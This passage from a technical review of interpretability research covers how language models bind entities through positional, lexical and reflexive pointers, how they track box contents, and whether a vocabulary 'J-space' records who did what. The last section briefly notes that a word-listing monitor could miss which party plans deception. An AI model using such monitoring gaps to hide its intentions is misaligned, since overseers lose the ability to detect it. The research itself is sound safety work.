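On BigToM, a separate set of more natural stories about belief, Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed a pointer at layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the original results. But the pointer's subspace differed significantly between the two sets, so a probe that finds the pointer in restaurant stories might fail on other texts, even if the model uses the same steps.

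The labels on the heads are also approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI system based on Claude Opus 4.1 analyse the heads of the box circuit, and several "value fetchers" did not consistently behave as described. Finding one circuit also doesn't show that it is the only one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the same search on a copying task found structurally different circuits for words of different frequency, and most of these circuits worked almost as well on the other words. The general steps of a lookup are therefore better established than the exact list of heads that carry them out.

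Length is a further limit, because in the middle of long lists models rely more on other kinds of pointer, according to *Mixing Mechanisms*.

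## Telling positional, lexical and reflexive pointers apart

Suppose an experimenter runs a model on context A twice, once with a question about Alice and once with a question about Bob, then copies the hidden state at the last token of Bob's question over the one at the last token of Alice's. If the model answers Bangkok to Alice's question, the copied state determines which country the model retrieves, but the result doesn't show how. The state could carry the index of the second pair, the name "Bob", or a pointer to the word "Thailand" itself, since any of these would lead the model to Thailand.

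Changing the order of the pairs helps tell the pointers apart, but it is not enough. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger) illustrates this with a simplified form of the test behind the lookback account. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam. What does Ann love?" The state patched into it comes from "Joe loves tea, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?" The model then answers "jam", the food in the original text's second pair, so it can evidently use a pair's position.

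But the test could hardly have detected lexical or reflexive pointers. A lexical pointer that carries the name "Ann" leads to "ale", which is also the answer if the patch does nothing. A reflexive pointer to "pie" has no target, because "pie" does not appear in the original text. And in a list of two, every pair is either first or last, where positional pointers work best.

The original text needs at least four pairs so that each of the three pointers, and a patch with no effect, would lead to a different answer.

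### Four pairs and four possible answers

The main test in *Mixing Mechanisms* uses pairs of texts like these:

Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

Counterfactual: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The researchers copy the hidden state at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run. The model's answer then depends on the information in that state.

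| Pointer | What it carries from the counterfactual | Answer in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | Nothing | tea |

The positional pointer is the order index from the earlier sections. A lexical pointer carries the identity of the word in the question. It works only if the hidden state at "ale" also contains information identifying Ann, so that an attention head can match the two.

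The reflexive pointer seems odd at first, since the model would already need to have found "pie" in order to point to it. It makes more sense for a question such as "Who loves tea?" Here the answer, Tim, comes before the tea, so the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and a lexical pointer for "tea" would find no match there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model takes a longer route:

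1. While the model reads the list, attention copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea".
2. The word "tea" in the question picks up this pointer from the earlier "tea".
3. The pointer moves to the last token, where an attention head uses it to go back and fetch "Tim".

They tested this route by blocking attention. On questions whose answer comes first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention in layers 8 to 12. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked the question word's attention to all the listed items in every layer. A lexical pointer needs only the word in the question, so it should still work with that attention blocked.

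### Long lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the test on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks, most with three items in each group, such as a person, a kind of music and an instrument. They tested two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups. In each model, they patched the last layer before the answer itself appears in the state. In Gemma-2-2B, this is layer 18.

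Position largely determined the answer when the positional pointer indicated a group at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, the positional answer accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. That figure probably understates the role of position, because many answers that matched none of the three pointers came from groups close to the positional one. The positional pointer seems to give the model an approximate location in the list, not an exact one.

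The hidden states for middle groups also overlapped, and more so in longer lists, while linear probes could tell the first and last groups apart from the rest. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a model confuses two binding IDs when their vectors are close together.

Longer lists also have more tokens, which could have caused the effect. To check, the researchers padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler until they had as many tokens as the lists of 20. The results were close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

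In the middle, the position of the answer within its group determines which of the other two pointers the model relies on. It uses mostly the reflexive pointer if the answer comes first, mostly the lexical pointer if it comes last, and both if it is in between. For context A, this suggests that a model would use a lexical pointer for "Where does Bob live?" and a reflexive one for "Who lives in Thailand?", to the extent that it doesn't rely on the positional pointer.

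The slides report accuracy above 98% as the list grows, even though the models rely less on position. In an ordinary question, all three pointers indicate the same group, and only the patch makes them conflict. When the researchers patched in a positional pointer that matched the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer that both indicated.

### A formula for the mixture

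*Mixing Mechanisms* also gives a formula that predicts the model's answers after a patch. Let *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R* be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The score for the candidate in group *i* is

*Y_i* = *w*_pos · N(*i*; *i_P*, σ²) + *w*_lex[*i_L*] · 1(*i* = *i_L*) + *w*_ref[*i_R*] · 1(*i* = *i_R*)

The first term is a bell curve centred on group *i_P*, so groups near it also get some of the score. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to a single group and nothing to any other. Their weights can differ from group to group. The width of the bell curve depends on where in the list of *n* groups it is centred:

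σ = α(*i_P*/*n*)² + β(*i_P*/*n*) + γ

Applying softmax to the scores gives the probabilities. The researchers fitted α, β, γ and the weights to the model's behaviour. In their main example, the fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

The four foods are a small worked example, with invented weights of 10 for position, 1 for the lexical term and 2 for the reflexive term. The scores use σ = 1, and the last column repeats the calculation with a narrower curve.

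| Food | Position | Other pointer | Score | Probability (σ = 1) | Probability (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 2.42 | 1 (lexical) | 3.42 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| jam | 3.99 | 0 | 3.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| pie | 2.42 | 2 (reflexive) | 4.42 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| tea | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With the wide curve, "pie" is the most likely answer even though position has the largest weight. The area under the curve is fixed, so a narrower curve is also taller. At σ = 0.5, the score for "jam", the positional answer, rises to 7.98, well above the others, although the weights are unchanged. A single positional weight can therefore produce both the strong effect at the ends of a list and the weak one in the middle.

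With the same numbers, accuracy can stay high because all three pointers indicate "ale" when an ordinary question asks about Ann. Position alone would give "ale" a probability of 0.79 at σ = 1, and the other two terms raise this to 0.99.

### How well the formula fits

To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for every combination of *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R* in lists of 20 and averaged the results for each combination, which gave 20³ = 8,000 probability distributions. They used 70% of these for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing. They measured fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 if the predicted distribution matches the model's exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B on the music task.

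| Account | Answer first in group | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bell curve for position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| One exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

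The full formula averages 0.95. An account in which the model always picks the exact group the positional pointer indicates averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. This account gives every other group zero probability, so it scores close to zero whenever the model usually picks a different one.

The 0.44 score therefore understates the positional account, because much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 comes from assuming that the model represents positions exactly. If position is allowed to blur, the positional account alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84, and between 0.78 and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B on the same task. The comparison still favours a mixture, since removing the lexical term lowers the score most when the answer comes last and removing the reflexive term lowers it most when the answer comes first, as expected from the earlier results.

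The 0.95 comes from comparing average distributions after patches that make the pointers conflict, so it is also not a rate of correct predictions. The researchers fitted the formula separately for each model and task.

They then tried less tidy texts. The pattern changed little across twelve phrasings, such as "was left in" and "ended up in". They also put filler sentences between the groups, such as "this is a known fact", which name nothing the model has to track. In Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task, the mixture changed little as the text grew to ten times its original length. With still more filler, the lexical pointer weakened and the positional one became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

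The researchers suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. This is plausible, but they chose filler that contained nothing that competes with the list, while real documents contain a lot of competing information.

### Separating a pointer from the answer

The main test does not distinguish a pointer to the answer from the answer itself. If the patched model answers "pie", the state it received might have held either one.

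To distinguish a pointer from a state that already holds the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual so that Ann loves cod, a food missing from the original text. A state that already holds the answer should make the model output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" should fail because the original text has no cod for an attention head to find.

At layer 18, Gemma-2-2B used the positional pointer, with its usual imprecision, instead of answering with the word missing from the original text. The same thing happened in a test of the lexical pointer that replaced "Ann" in the counterfactual with a name that wasn't in the original text. So at this depth, the lexical and reflexive pointers work only if they match something in the text.

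The model might instead have had "cod" ready but suppressed it because the word never appeared in the text. The researchers checked this by repeating the patch one layer later. This time the model output the missing word, so nothing was preventing it from giving an answer from outside the text. Between the two layers, the state had changed from holding a pointer to holding the answer.

Blocking attention supported the same conclusion. When the last token could not attend to the word the reflexive pointer indicated, patching layer 18 no longer produced that word. Patching layer 19 still did, because the result no longer depended on a lookup.

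The change is as abrupt as the one Zhou found in Gemma-3-4B. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports that in a vision-language model, too, the answer letter replaces the pointer at the colon from layer 30 onward.

### Differences between models

All nine models in this study apply rotary position embedding in every layer, but many newer models don't. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the test on 22 models. Thirteen use rotary embedding in every layer, and nine are hybrids. Some hybrids use different rotary settings in different layers, and others leave out position information in some layers.

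The positional answer was the most common of the three in all 13 standard models, while the lexical or the reflexive answer was the most common in all nine hybrids. At the extremes, the standard model Qwen2.5-72B gave the positional answer 46.0% of the time, the lexical one 8.4% and the reflexive one 16.4%, while the figures for the hybrid Gemma-4-2B were 17.1%, 33.1% and 28.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B, a standard model, came close to the hybrid pattern, giving the positional answer 24.1% of the time and the lexical one 23.1%. The difference between the groups is an average over tasks and doesn't hold for every task.

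These models differ in many ways besides how they handle position, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same training settings. One was standard. Another alternated ordinary long-range layers with short-range layers that attend only to the nearest 128 tokens, and used rotary embedding in both. The third had the same alternation but used rotary embedding only in the short-range layers. On the boxes task, the first two gave the positional answer 17.6% and 19.4% of the time, and the third only 10.0%. The third gave the lexical answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the standard model. The drop in positional answers therefore seems to come from removing position information from the long-range layers, although even the standard small model relied mostly on words in this task.

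They also trained linear probes on the hidden state at each box's letter, in lists of 20 boxes. A probe for the box's place in the list was right 94.8% of the time in the standard model and 82.7% in the third model. A probe for the object in the box was right 99.0% of the time in the standard model and 99.4% in the third, compared with about 1% for guessing.

The second probe bears on whether bindings are invisible, because it decoded the pairing of a box with its object from one position, without comparing two tags. The pairing was present there in linear form, though a probe trained to predict the box's letter at the same position would miss it.

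Relying on words has drawbacks as well as benefits. In one test, a long text contained four numbers, each labeled with four hyphenated words, and the model had to give the number for one label. When the labels shared two words, the standard small model was right 84.6% of the time and the third model 57.4%. But when a single label had several numbers and the model had to list them all, the third model scored 80.8 and the standard one 35.0. We would expect both results if the third model finds things by name, but they don't prove that the pointers cause the difference.

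This list of three pointers may also be incomplete. Enouen and Galhotra looked briefly at three models that replace much of their attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. In two of those models, nearly half of the answers matched none of the pointers.

### Pointers that depend on words

Lexical and reflexive pointers are less abstract than an order index, because a pointer for "Ann" differs from a pointer for "Joe". So the claim that models bind entities only with tags that don't identify a word is too strong. It seems to describe short lists and the ends of long ones fairly well, at least in models with standard position embedding.

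Word-based pointers are compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's swaps, even though the swaps gave no sign that the state at a country records who lives there. The tests with missing words show that a model falls back on position when its lexical pointer finds no match, and position is enough when there are only two pairs. The swaps therefore show that the model didn't need a record of the resident's name, but it may still have had one.

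Attention heads provide evidence that positional and lexical matching occur together. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attend to the right box in a list of nine. It compared how the heads' queries align with the keys of matching and non-matching boxes, defining a match first by order and then by the object in the question. Order took up two or three dimensions, and word identity usually took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. The study did not test for reflexive pointers.

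At the other extreme, *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a text-only model that matches colours, shapes and items by position alone. Probes could not recover the colour or shape at the entity positions at any stage, and matching by position failed on longer sequences, where the position indices were unfamiliar.

None of these studies reads the three pointers with a vocabulary lens. They rely on patching, probes and the analysis of queries and keys.

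A lens is more likely to reveal a word-based pointer than an order index. If the model stores Ann's identity at "ale" in a form close to the one it uses to output her name, a lens at "ale" would list "Ann" as well as the drink, and a reader could see the pairing. The model could just as well store her identity along directions that an attention head can match but the unembedding hardly responds to, as with the counts that Garcia's probe recovered. The lens would then show only the drink.

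One could find out by applying a lens at each food in a list like Ann's and comparing the rank of the right name with the ranks of the other names already mentioned. The order of the names and their distance from the food would have to vary, because the nearest name might rank highest just because it is recent. A lens at the end of the question would be harder to interpret. "Ann" could appear there just because the question mentions her, and "pie" could be either a reflexive pointer or the answer.

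## Following bindings when the facts change

In the texts discussed so far, each fact stays true throughout. But people in stories move house and objects change owners, so a model that never revised its stored pairings would give outdated answers.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, test how models handle such changes. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to twelve operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them from one box to another. The last sentence is unfinished, and the model has to complete it with the right objects. A shortened example in the same style is

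"The peach is in Box 1. The jar is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Move the peach from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 2 contains the"

and the answer is "peach".

A model could solve this by keeping a table of every box's contents and updating it after each sentence. Decoding that table would then show where everything was at any point in the text. But the model could also work out a box's contents only when the last sentence names that box, and then there would be no table to decode.

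Many of these questions don't require tracking. Each operation affects at most two boxes, and if none affects the box in the question, the model can copy the answer from the initial description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore reports accuracy separately for each number of operations on that box.

The same problem weakens the evidence from Alchemy, the beaker texts on which Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes in 2021. Kim and Schuster reanalysed those results and found that in 87.6% of cases the beaker had either kept its initial contents or ended up empty, which a single word like "drain" can reveal. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in only 3.1% of the others. The results therefore give almost no evidence that the hidden states track changes to a beaker's contents.

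### Looking for the table

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, by Tang, Zhao and colleagues, looks for the table in CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code. The researchers trained three sets of 100 linear probes, one per object, on the hidden state at the final "the". They report accuracy on the objects the text mentions, because a probe could score well on the rest by always answering "not present".

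- The global probes predict which box an object is in, if any. Their accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer, where chance is about 0.12.
- The local probes predict whether an object is in the box named in the question. Their accuracy reached about 0.9, where chance is about 0.5.
- The mention probes predict whether the text mentions an object at all, and did so with high accuracy.

So at the end of the text, the hidden state records which objects have been mentioned and roughly which ones are in the box in question, but very little about where the other objects are.

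The table might have existed earlier, before the question made most of it irrelevant. Tang and colleagues also tried the full stop after the last operation, but no position they tested gave better results than the final "the". They then trained probes at the box labels inside the operations, to predict what was in each box at that point. These probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were really there. The corresponding figures for the local probes at the final "the" were 63% and 57%. (Accuracy hides this difference, at 88% and 89%, because most of the objects in a text are not in any given box.)

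Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel at the last token. If the model instead worked through the operations one at a time once it knew which box mattered, with one operation in each successive group of layers, the box's earlier contents should become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. On texts that the model answered correctly, both were most readable at around the same layers.

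This evidence has two weaknesses. A linear probe can rule out a finished table only at the position it reads, so the model could still keep tags at separate positions that an attention head would have to compare. CodeLlama-13B is also bad at the task. On the prompts used for the probes, it listed exactly the right objects for only 12.6% of non-empty boxes after one operation on the box, and 28.5% after two. We wouldn't expect a model that gets the contents wrong this often to have a clear table.

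The probes gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, which reaches 91.3% accuracy after one operation when it first sees two worked examples. But the probing prompts had no examples, and without them its accuracy was 28.8%. The probes therefore don't firmly establish that a model has no table when it is tracking the boxes reliably.

### Putting objects in

A sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1" seems to create the same kind of pairing as the initial description. Tang and colleagues used path patching to trace one circuit for objects in the description and another for objects that a later sentence puts in a box. Both had the same four stages as the box circuit described earlier. The two circuits overlapped considerably in their late heads, which pass on positions and copy objects, but barely in their early heads.

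To compare the signals as well as the heads, they wrote a second text with new objects and the sentences in a different order. When they copied the last token's hidden state from this text into the original run, the model named objects from the original text, at the positions the second text pointed to. They then searched for a small set of directions that was enough to produce this effect for objects in the description. The same directions worked about as well for objects that the text had put in later, and directions found for those later objects also worked for the description. The model therefore uses a shared subspace to send positions for both kinds of sentence.

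If the model stores "the peach is in Box 1" and "put the watch into Box 1" as two separate pairings, it has to collect both to list what is in Box 1. On texts with a single put operation, the first word of CodeLlama-13B's answer was a correct object 91% of the time, but it gave the complete contents only about 19% of the time. It usually listed only the original objects or only the new ones.

### Taking objects out

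Removal is harder to study because the correct answer leaves something out. Tang and colleagues compared the final scores of objects in the same text with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". The sentence raised the scores of most objects, possibly because it makes clearer that the answer should be an object. The apple's score hardly changed on average, so it fell relative to the others. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about a different box. The model thus seems to suppress "apple" as an answer for every box.

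To find where this signal comes from, they trained probes to classify each pair of an object and a box as absent, present or removed. In a removal sentence, the probes could detect "removed" at both the object and the box label, most clearly in about layers 5 to 10, and were more accurate at the label. The researchers then erased the directions the probes used, one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object made the model name the removed object again, while it still named the box's other contents. Erasing them at the box label had no effect on whether the model named the removed object.

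The model uses the removal tag on the object's name and seems not to use the signal at the box label, though that signal is more decodable. In the original box texts, a tag on the object alone is enough because every object in a text is different, so an apple removed from one box can't also be in another.

Tang and colleagues didn't apply a vocabulary lens to the removal tag, so the words the tag would produce are unknown. Their closest result, a comparison of scores, suggests that a reader could easily miss a removal in the model's output. The apple's score barely changes, so the reader would need the ranking for the same text without the removal sentence to see that anything had happened.

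It is also unclear how the tag reaches the last token. The researchers tried to transfer a removal by position, as they had done for put operations, but this changed the answer as predicted in about 15% of cases at best. The tags don't accumulate into a list. At the box label of each new operation, probes trained to recover all the changes so far performed close to chance.

### Failures that the removal tag predicts

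If removal suppresses a word everywhere, the model should wrongly leave the word out in texts where it is still a correct answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag in a single layer restored it.

| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
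|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it, and asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold a pill, and the text removes one and asks about the other | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach, puts it in another box and asks about that box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first two situations support the account well, because the models fail often and erasing the tag usually repairs the failure. The repair rates are for the best layer, so they may be somewhat high. In the third situation, the larger model almost never fails, and its repair rate of 50% rests on only about three texts. The smaller model fails often there, and erasing the tag seldom helps. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model must also work out that the peach went back in after it came out, and erasing a tag doesn't tell it the order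 of events.

The erasing experiments suggest that moving an object puts a removal tag on it and a presence tag at the label of its new box. If the removal tag suppresses the object for every box, the model must somehow override it for the new one, and these experiments don't show how.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, by Oh and Demberg, studies an operation that moves objects without naming them. In the basic example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then has an instruction to swap the items in Boxes R and S, followed by a question about what Box R contains.

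Oh and Demberg compare two hypotheses. Under a global state update, the model revises its representation of the boxes as soon as it reads the swap, so that Box R is now bound to the sock. Under retrieval-conditioned rebinding, it leaves the original bindings in place and changes which binding ID it looks up when the question comes. If the three pairs have IDs 0, 1 and 2, a swap of boxes *i* and *j* is the remapping

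ρ(*k*) = *j* if *k* = *i*; *i* if *k* = *j*; *k* otherwise

When asked about Box R, the model starts with ID 0. The remapping changes this to 1, so the model fetches the sock, which has had ID 1 since the beginning.

Oh and Demberg first traced how information flows in Gemma-2-9B by copying hidden states between texts. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, while information about the two boxes had its effect mainly from the swap sentence onwards. They take this as evidence for rebinding at retrieval, because a full update should have routed information about the sock through the new representation of Box R.

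A second comparison tests the timing more directly. If the model updated all three boxes as it read the swap, the hidden state at the full stop after the swap should carry their new contents. Copying that state from another text had only a limited effect, and only on questions about one box. Copying the state at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect on questions about all three. The model therefore has some information about the swap before it reads the question, but does most of the updating afterwards. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

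Path patching then identified a small circuit. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. An answer counts as correct if the right object outscores the other candidates, so guessing among three objects would give 0.33. The circuits in three other models were also small. For example, 40 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B gave an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the full model.

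One group of heads seems to hold the remapped pointer. As described earlier, giving these heads the attention weights from a text that pointed to the first box raised the score of "rabbit" by 6.79. As a control, Oh and Demberg used weights from a text with different objects but the same boxes and the same swap, so the weights still pointed to the same place. Those weights raised the score of "egg", the other text's object in that place, by only 0.26.

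### Differences between Gemma and Llama

Oh and Demberg tested whether these heads match binding IDs by adding averaged difference vectors to shift the IDs in the heads' queries and keys, much as in a mean intervention. As with names and countries, shifting only the queries or only the keys should make the heads match the wrong pair, and shifting both should restore the right one. The table shows the change in attention towards the wrong pair, as the logarithm of the ratio of attention between the two pairs.

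| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as ID matching predicts. Shifting the query multiplied the ratio by about 14, and shifting both the query and the keys cancelled the effect on attention. Gemma-3-12B shows the same pattern, but so weakly that it adds little support. In the two Llama models, shifting the keys moved attention to the wrong pair, and shifting the query too did not move it back.

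Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama carries the binding information mainly in the keys. But the keys can't be the whole explanation if the heads read from different boxes for different questions. The keys at the boxes and objects come from text before the question, so they are the same for every question, and any difference in where a head reads must come from the query. The Llama queries may hold the pointer in a form that an averaged difference doesn't capture, a possibility Oh and Demberg allow for in their limitations.

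### Models that compute the state after every step

Both studies suggest that models do most of the computation only when they reach the question. But models can learn to update the state at each step of a sequence. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to output the current order of the objects.

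The obvious method would be to apply one rearrangement after another. The models didn't appear to do this. Their hidden states fit a method that combines neighbouring rearrangements in groups that double in size. For four rearrangements *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, one layer computes the combined effects *ab* and *cd*, and the next combines these into *abcd*. In general, the hidden state at position *t* after layer *l* is

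*h*(*t*, *l*) = *h*(*t* − 2^(*l*−1), *l* − 1) · *h*(*t*, *l* − 1)

where the dot means applying the first rearrangement and then the second. Each layer doubles the number of steps that a hidden state covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps.

Two kinds of evidence support this account. The share of positions at which a linear probe could read the current order grew roughly exponentially with depth, as repeated doubling predicts. In Li and colleagues' patching experiments, the deeper the layer, the longer the stretch of early positions that no longer affected the final answer. As a shortcut, some of the models first computed whether the order was an odd or even number of two-object swaps away from the start, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the doubling method for the rest.

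These models end up with the current state of all the objects at every position, so in that sense they are incremental. But they don't simulate the changes one at a time, and their intermediate layers hold combined rearrangements rather than the contents of each place. This is a little like the remapping of IDs in the swap experiments, except that these models compute the rearrangements at every position without needing a question.

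### Why the tasks may lead to different methods

The most obvious difference is that Li and colleagues trained their models by scoring them on the full state after every step, so the models had to compute it. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word, and after "Remove the jar from Box 2." the next word rarely depends on what is in the other six boxes.

Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in their operations is another cause. A model that reads "Move the peach from Box 1 to Box 2" can find the peach later by looking for the last sentence that mentions it, without knowing what was in Box 1. But Oh and Demberg's swaps name only the boxes, and their models still did most of the computation at retrieval, so naming the objects can't fully explain the difference.

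The basic swap test has only one swap, so the model never has to combine two. Suppose the text swaps Boxes R and S, then Boxes S and T, and asks what is in Box T. The model has to trace the second swap back from T to S, then the first from S to R, where the rabbit started. If it applied the swaps in reading order, the first wouldn't affect T and the second would lead to S, where the sock started. Each additional swap can add another step. Put operations are much easier to combine in parallel, because the order in which objects go into a box doesn't change its final contents.

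The box task can require this kind of chaining too. In one variant by Kim and Schuster, an operation moves the contents of a box without naming them. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses such moves throughout its advanced version of the task, which makes the chain of dependencies deeper and harder for a standard transformer to follow. Tang and colleagues trained their probes on texts that always name the object, so the probes don't show what a model does with these moves.

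Performance also depends on whether an update refers to existing values. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels of update: setting a variable once, resetting it to a new value, changing it based on its own value (such as adding 5), and setting it from another variable, as a swap does. Recent Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems.

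Written reasoning shows a similar contrast. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that when updates move entities by a number of places, models tend to collect each entity's updates and add them up out of sequence, which works because sums don't depend on order. When the updates were swaps, the weaker models failed to update the state coherently.

None of these studies varies the training and the type of operation separately. An experiment could do so by training copies of the same pretrained model on different box texts. Some texts would ask for the contents of every box after each sentence, and others would ask about a single box at the end. Each kind would come with and without chains of unnamed moves. If global probes at the full stops succeeded only in the models asked about every box, the training would explain most of the difference. If they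 succeeded wherever the moves formed chains, the type of operation would matter more.

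## Testing whether a vocabulary-based workspace records who did what

"The model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" describe different situations using the same concepts. A monitor that lists the words active in a model's hidden states might list "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" for both. To tell them apart, it would also need to identify who acts (linguists call this the agent) and who is acted upon (the patient).

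Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a workspace because they think the model uses it to hold concepts for silent reasoning and to report on them. They left open whether it also records who did what. Dawlah and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the only one of the three with further training to follow instructions. Theirs seems to be the only direct test so far.

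### The case for the workspace

The J-space is small, but it has a large effect on what models report. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each of many concepts by averaging hidden states, then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Swapping the J-space component for that of another item brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

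They found a similar difference for unspoken steps in reasoning, such as "spider" in a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the J-space component of the intermediate concept changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. So the remainder had most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers.

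Other tasks hardly need the J-space. The researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, across a band of layers. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. But the model still did about as well as before on SQuAD, which tests whether it can answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage. Finding the right phrase must often depend on who did what, so this suggests that models can look up at least some bindings without the J-space. SQuAD was not designed to test roles, though, and a model can answer some of its questions by matching words.

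### Reading roles from four parts of the hidden state

The sentences in Dawlah and colleagues' main experiment are about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. They use four grammatical constructions, including active and passive sentences and sentences about giving. With the balanced sets of four described earlier, this makes 2,400 sentences per model.

The researchers took hidden states from about three quarters of the way through each model and trained linear probes to predict whether a given person was the agent or the patient. They compared four inputs: the full hidden state, its J-space component (built from at most 16 lens vectors), the remainder, and the state's projection onto a random subspace of the same rank as the J-space component. The random subspace controls for size, because 16 dimensions give a probe much less information than the 5,120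 of Qwen's full state.

These are the accuracies at the end of the sentence, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Removing the J-space component barely lowers the probe's accuracy, so nearly all the role information the probe uses is available outside that component. A probe given only the J-space component does slightly better than guessing and slightly worse than one given the random subspace.

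The near-perfect accuracies come from testing probes on the same pairs of people they were trained on, not on new pairs, as stated earlier. For example, a probe trained on some sentences about the doctor and the nurse was tested on other sentences about them. It couldn't succeed by using who came first, because the design balances order against role. But it could learn something specific to the pair, such as a direction for "the doctor did it".

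The results are much weaker on new pairs. At the end of the sentence, every input scored below chance, including the full state at 0.283. Dawlah and colleagues attribute these scores to the probing setup. At the person's own word, the full state scored between 0.594 and 0.644 and the J-space between 0.510 and 0.524. The random subspace scored 0.713 in Qwen, compared with 0.594 for the full state. A projection can't contain more information than the state it comes from, so the probe must have generalised better with fewer dimensions. Small differences between these inputs are therefore a poor measure of how much role information each one holds.

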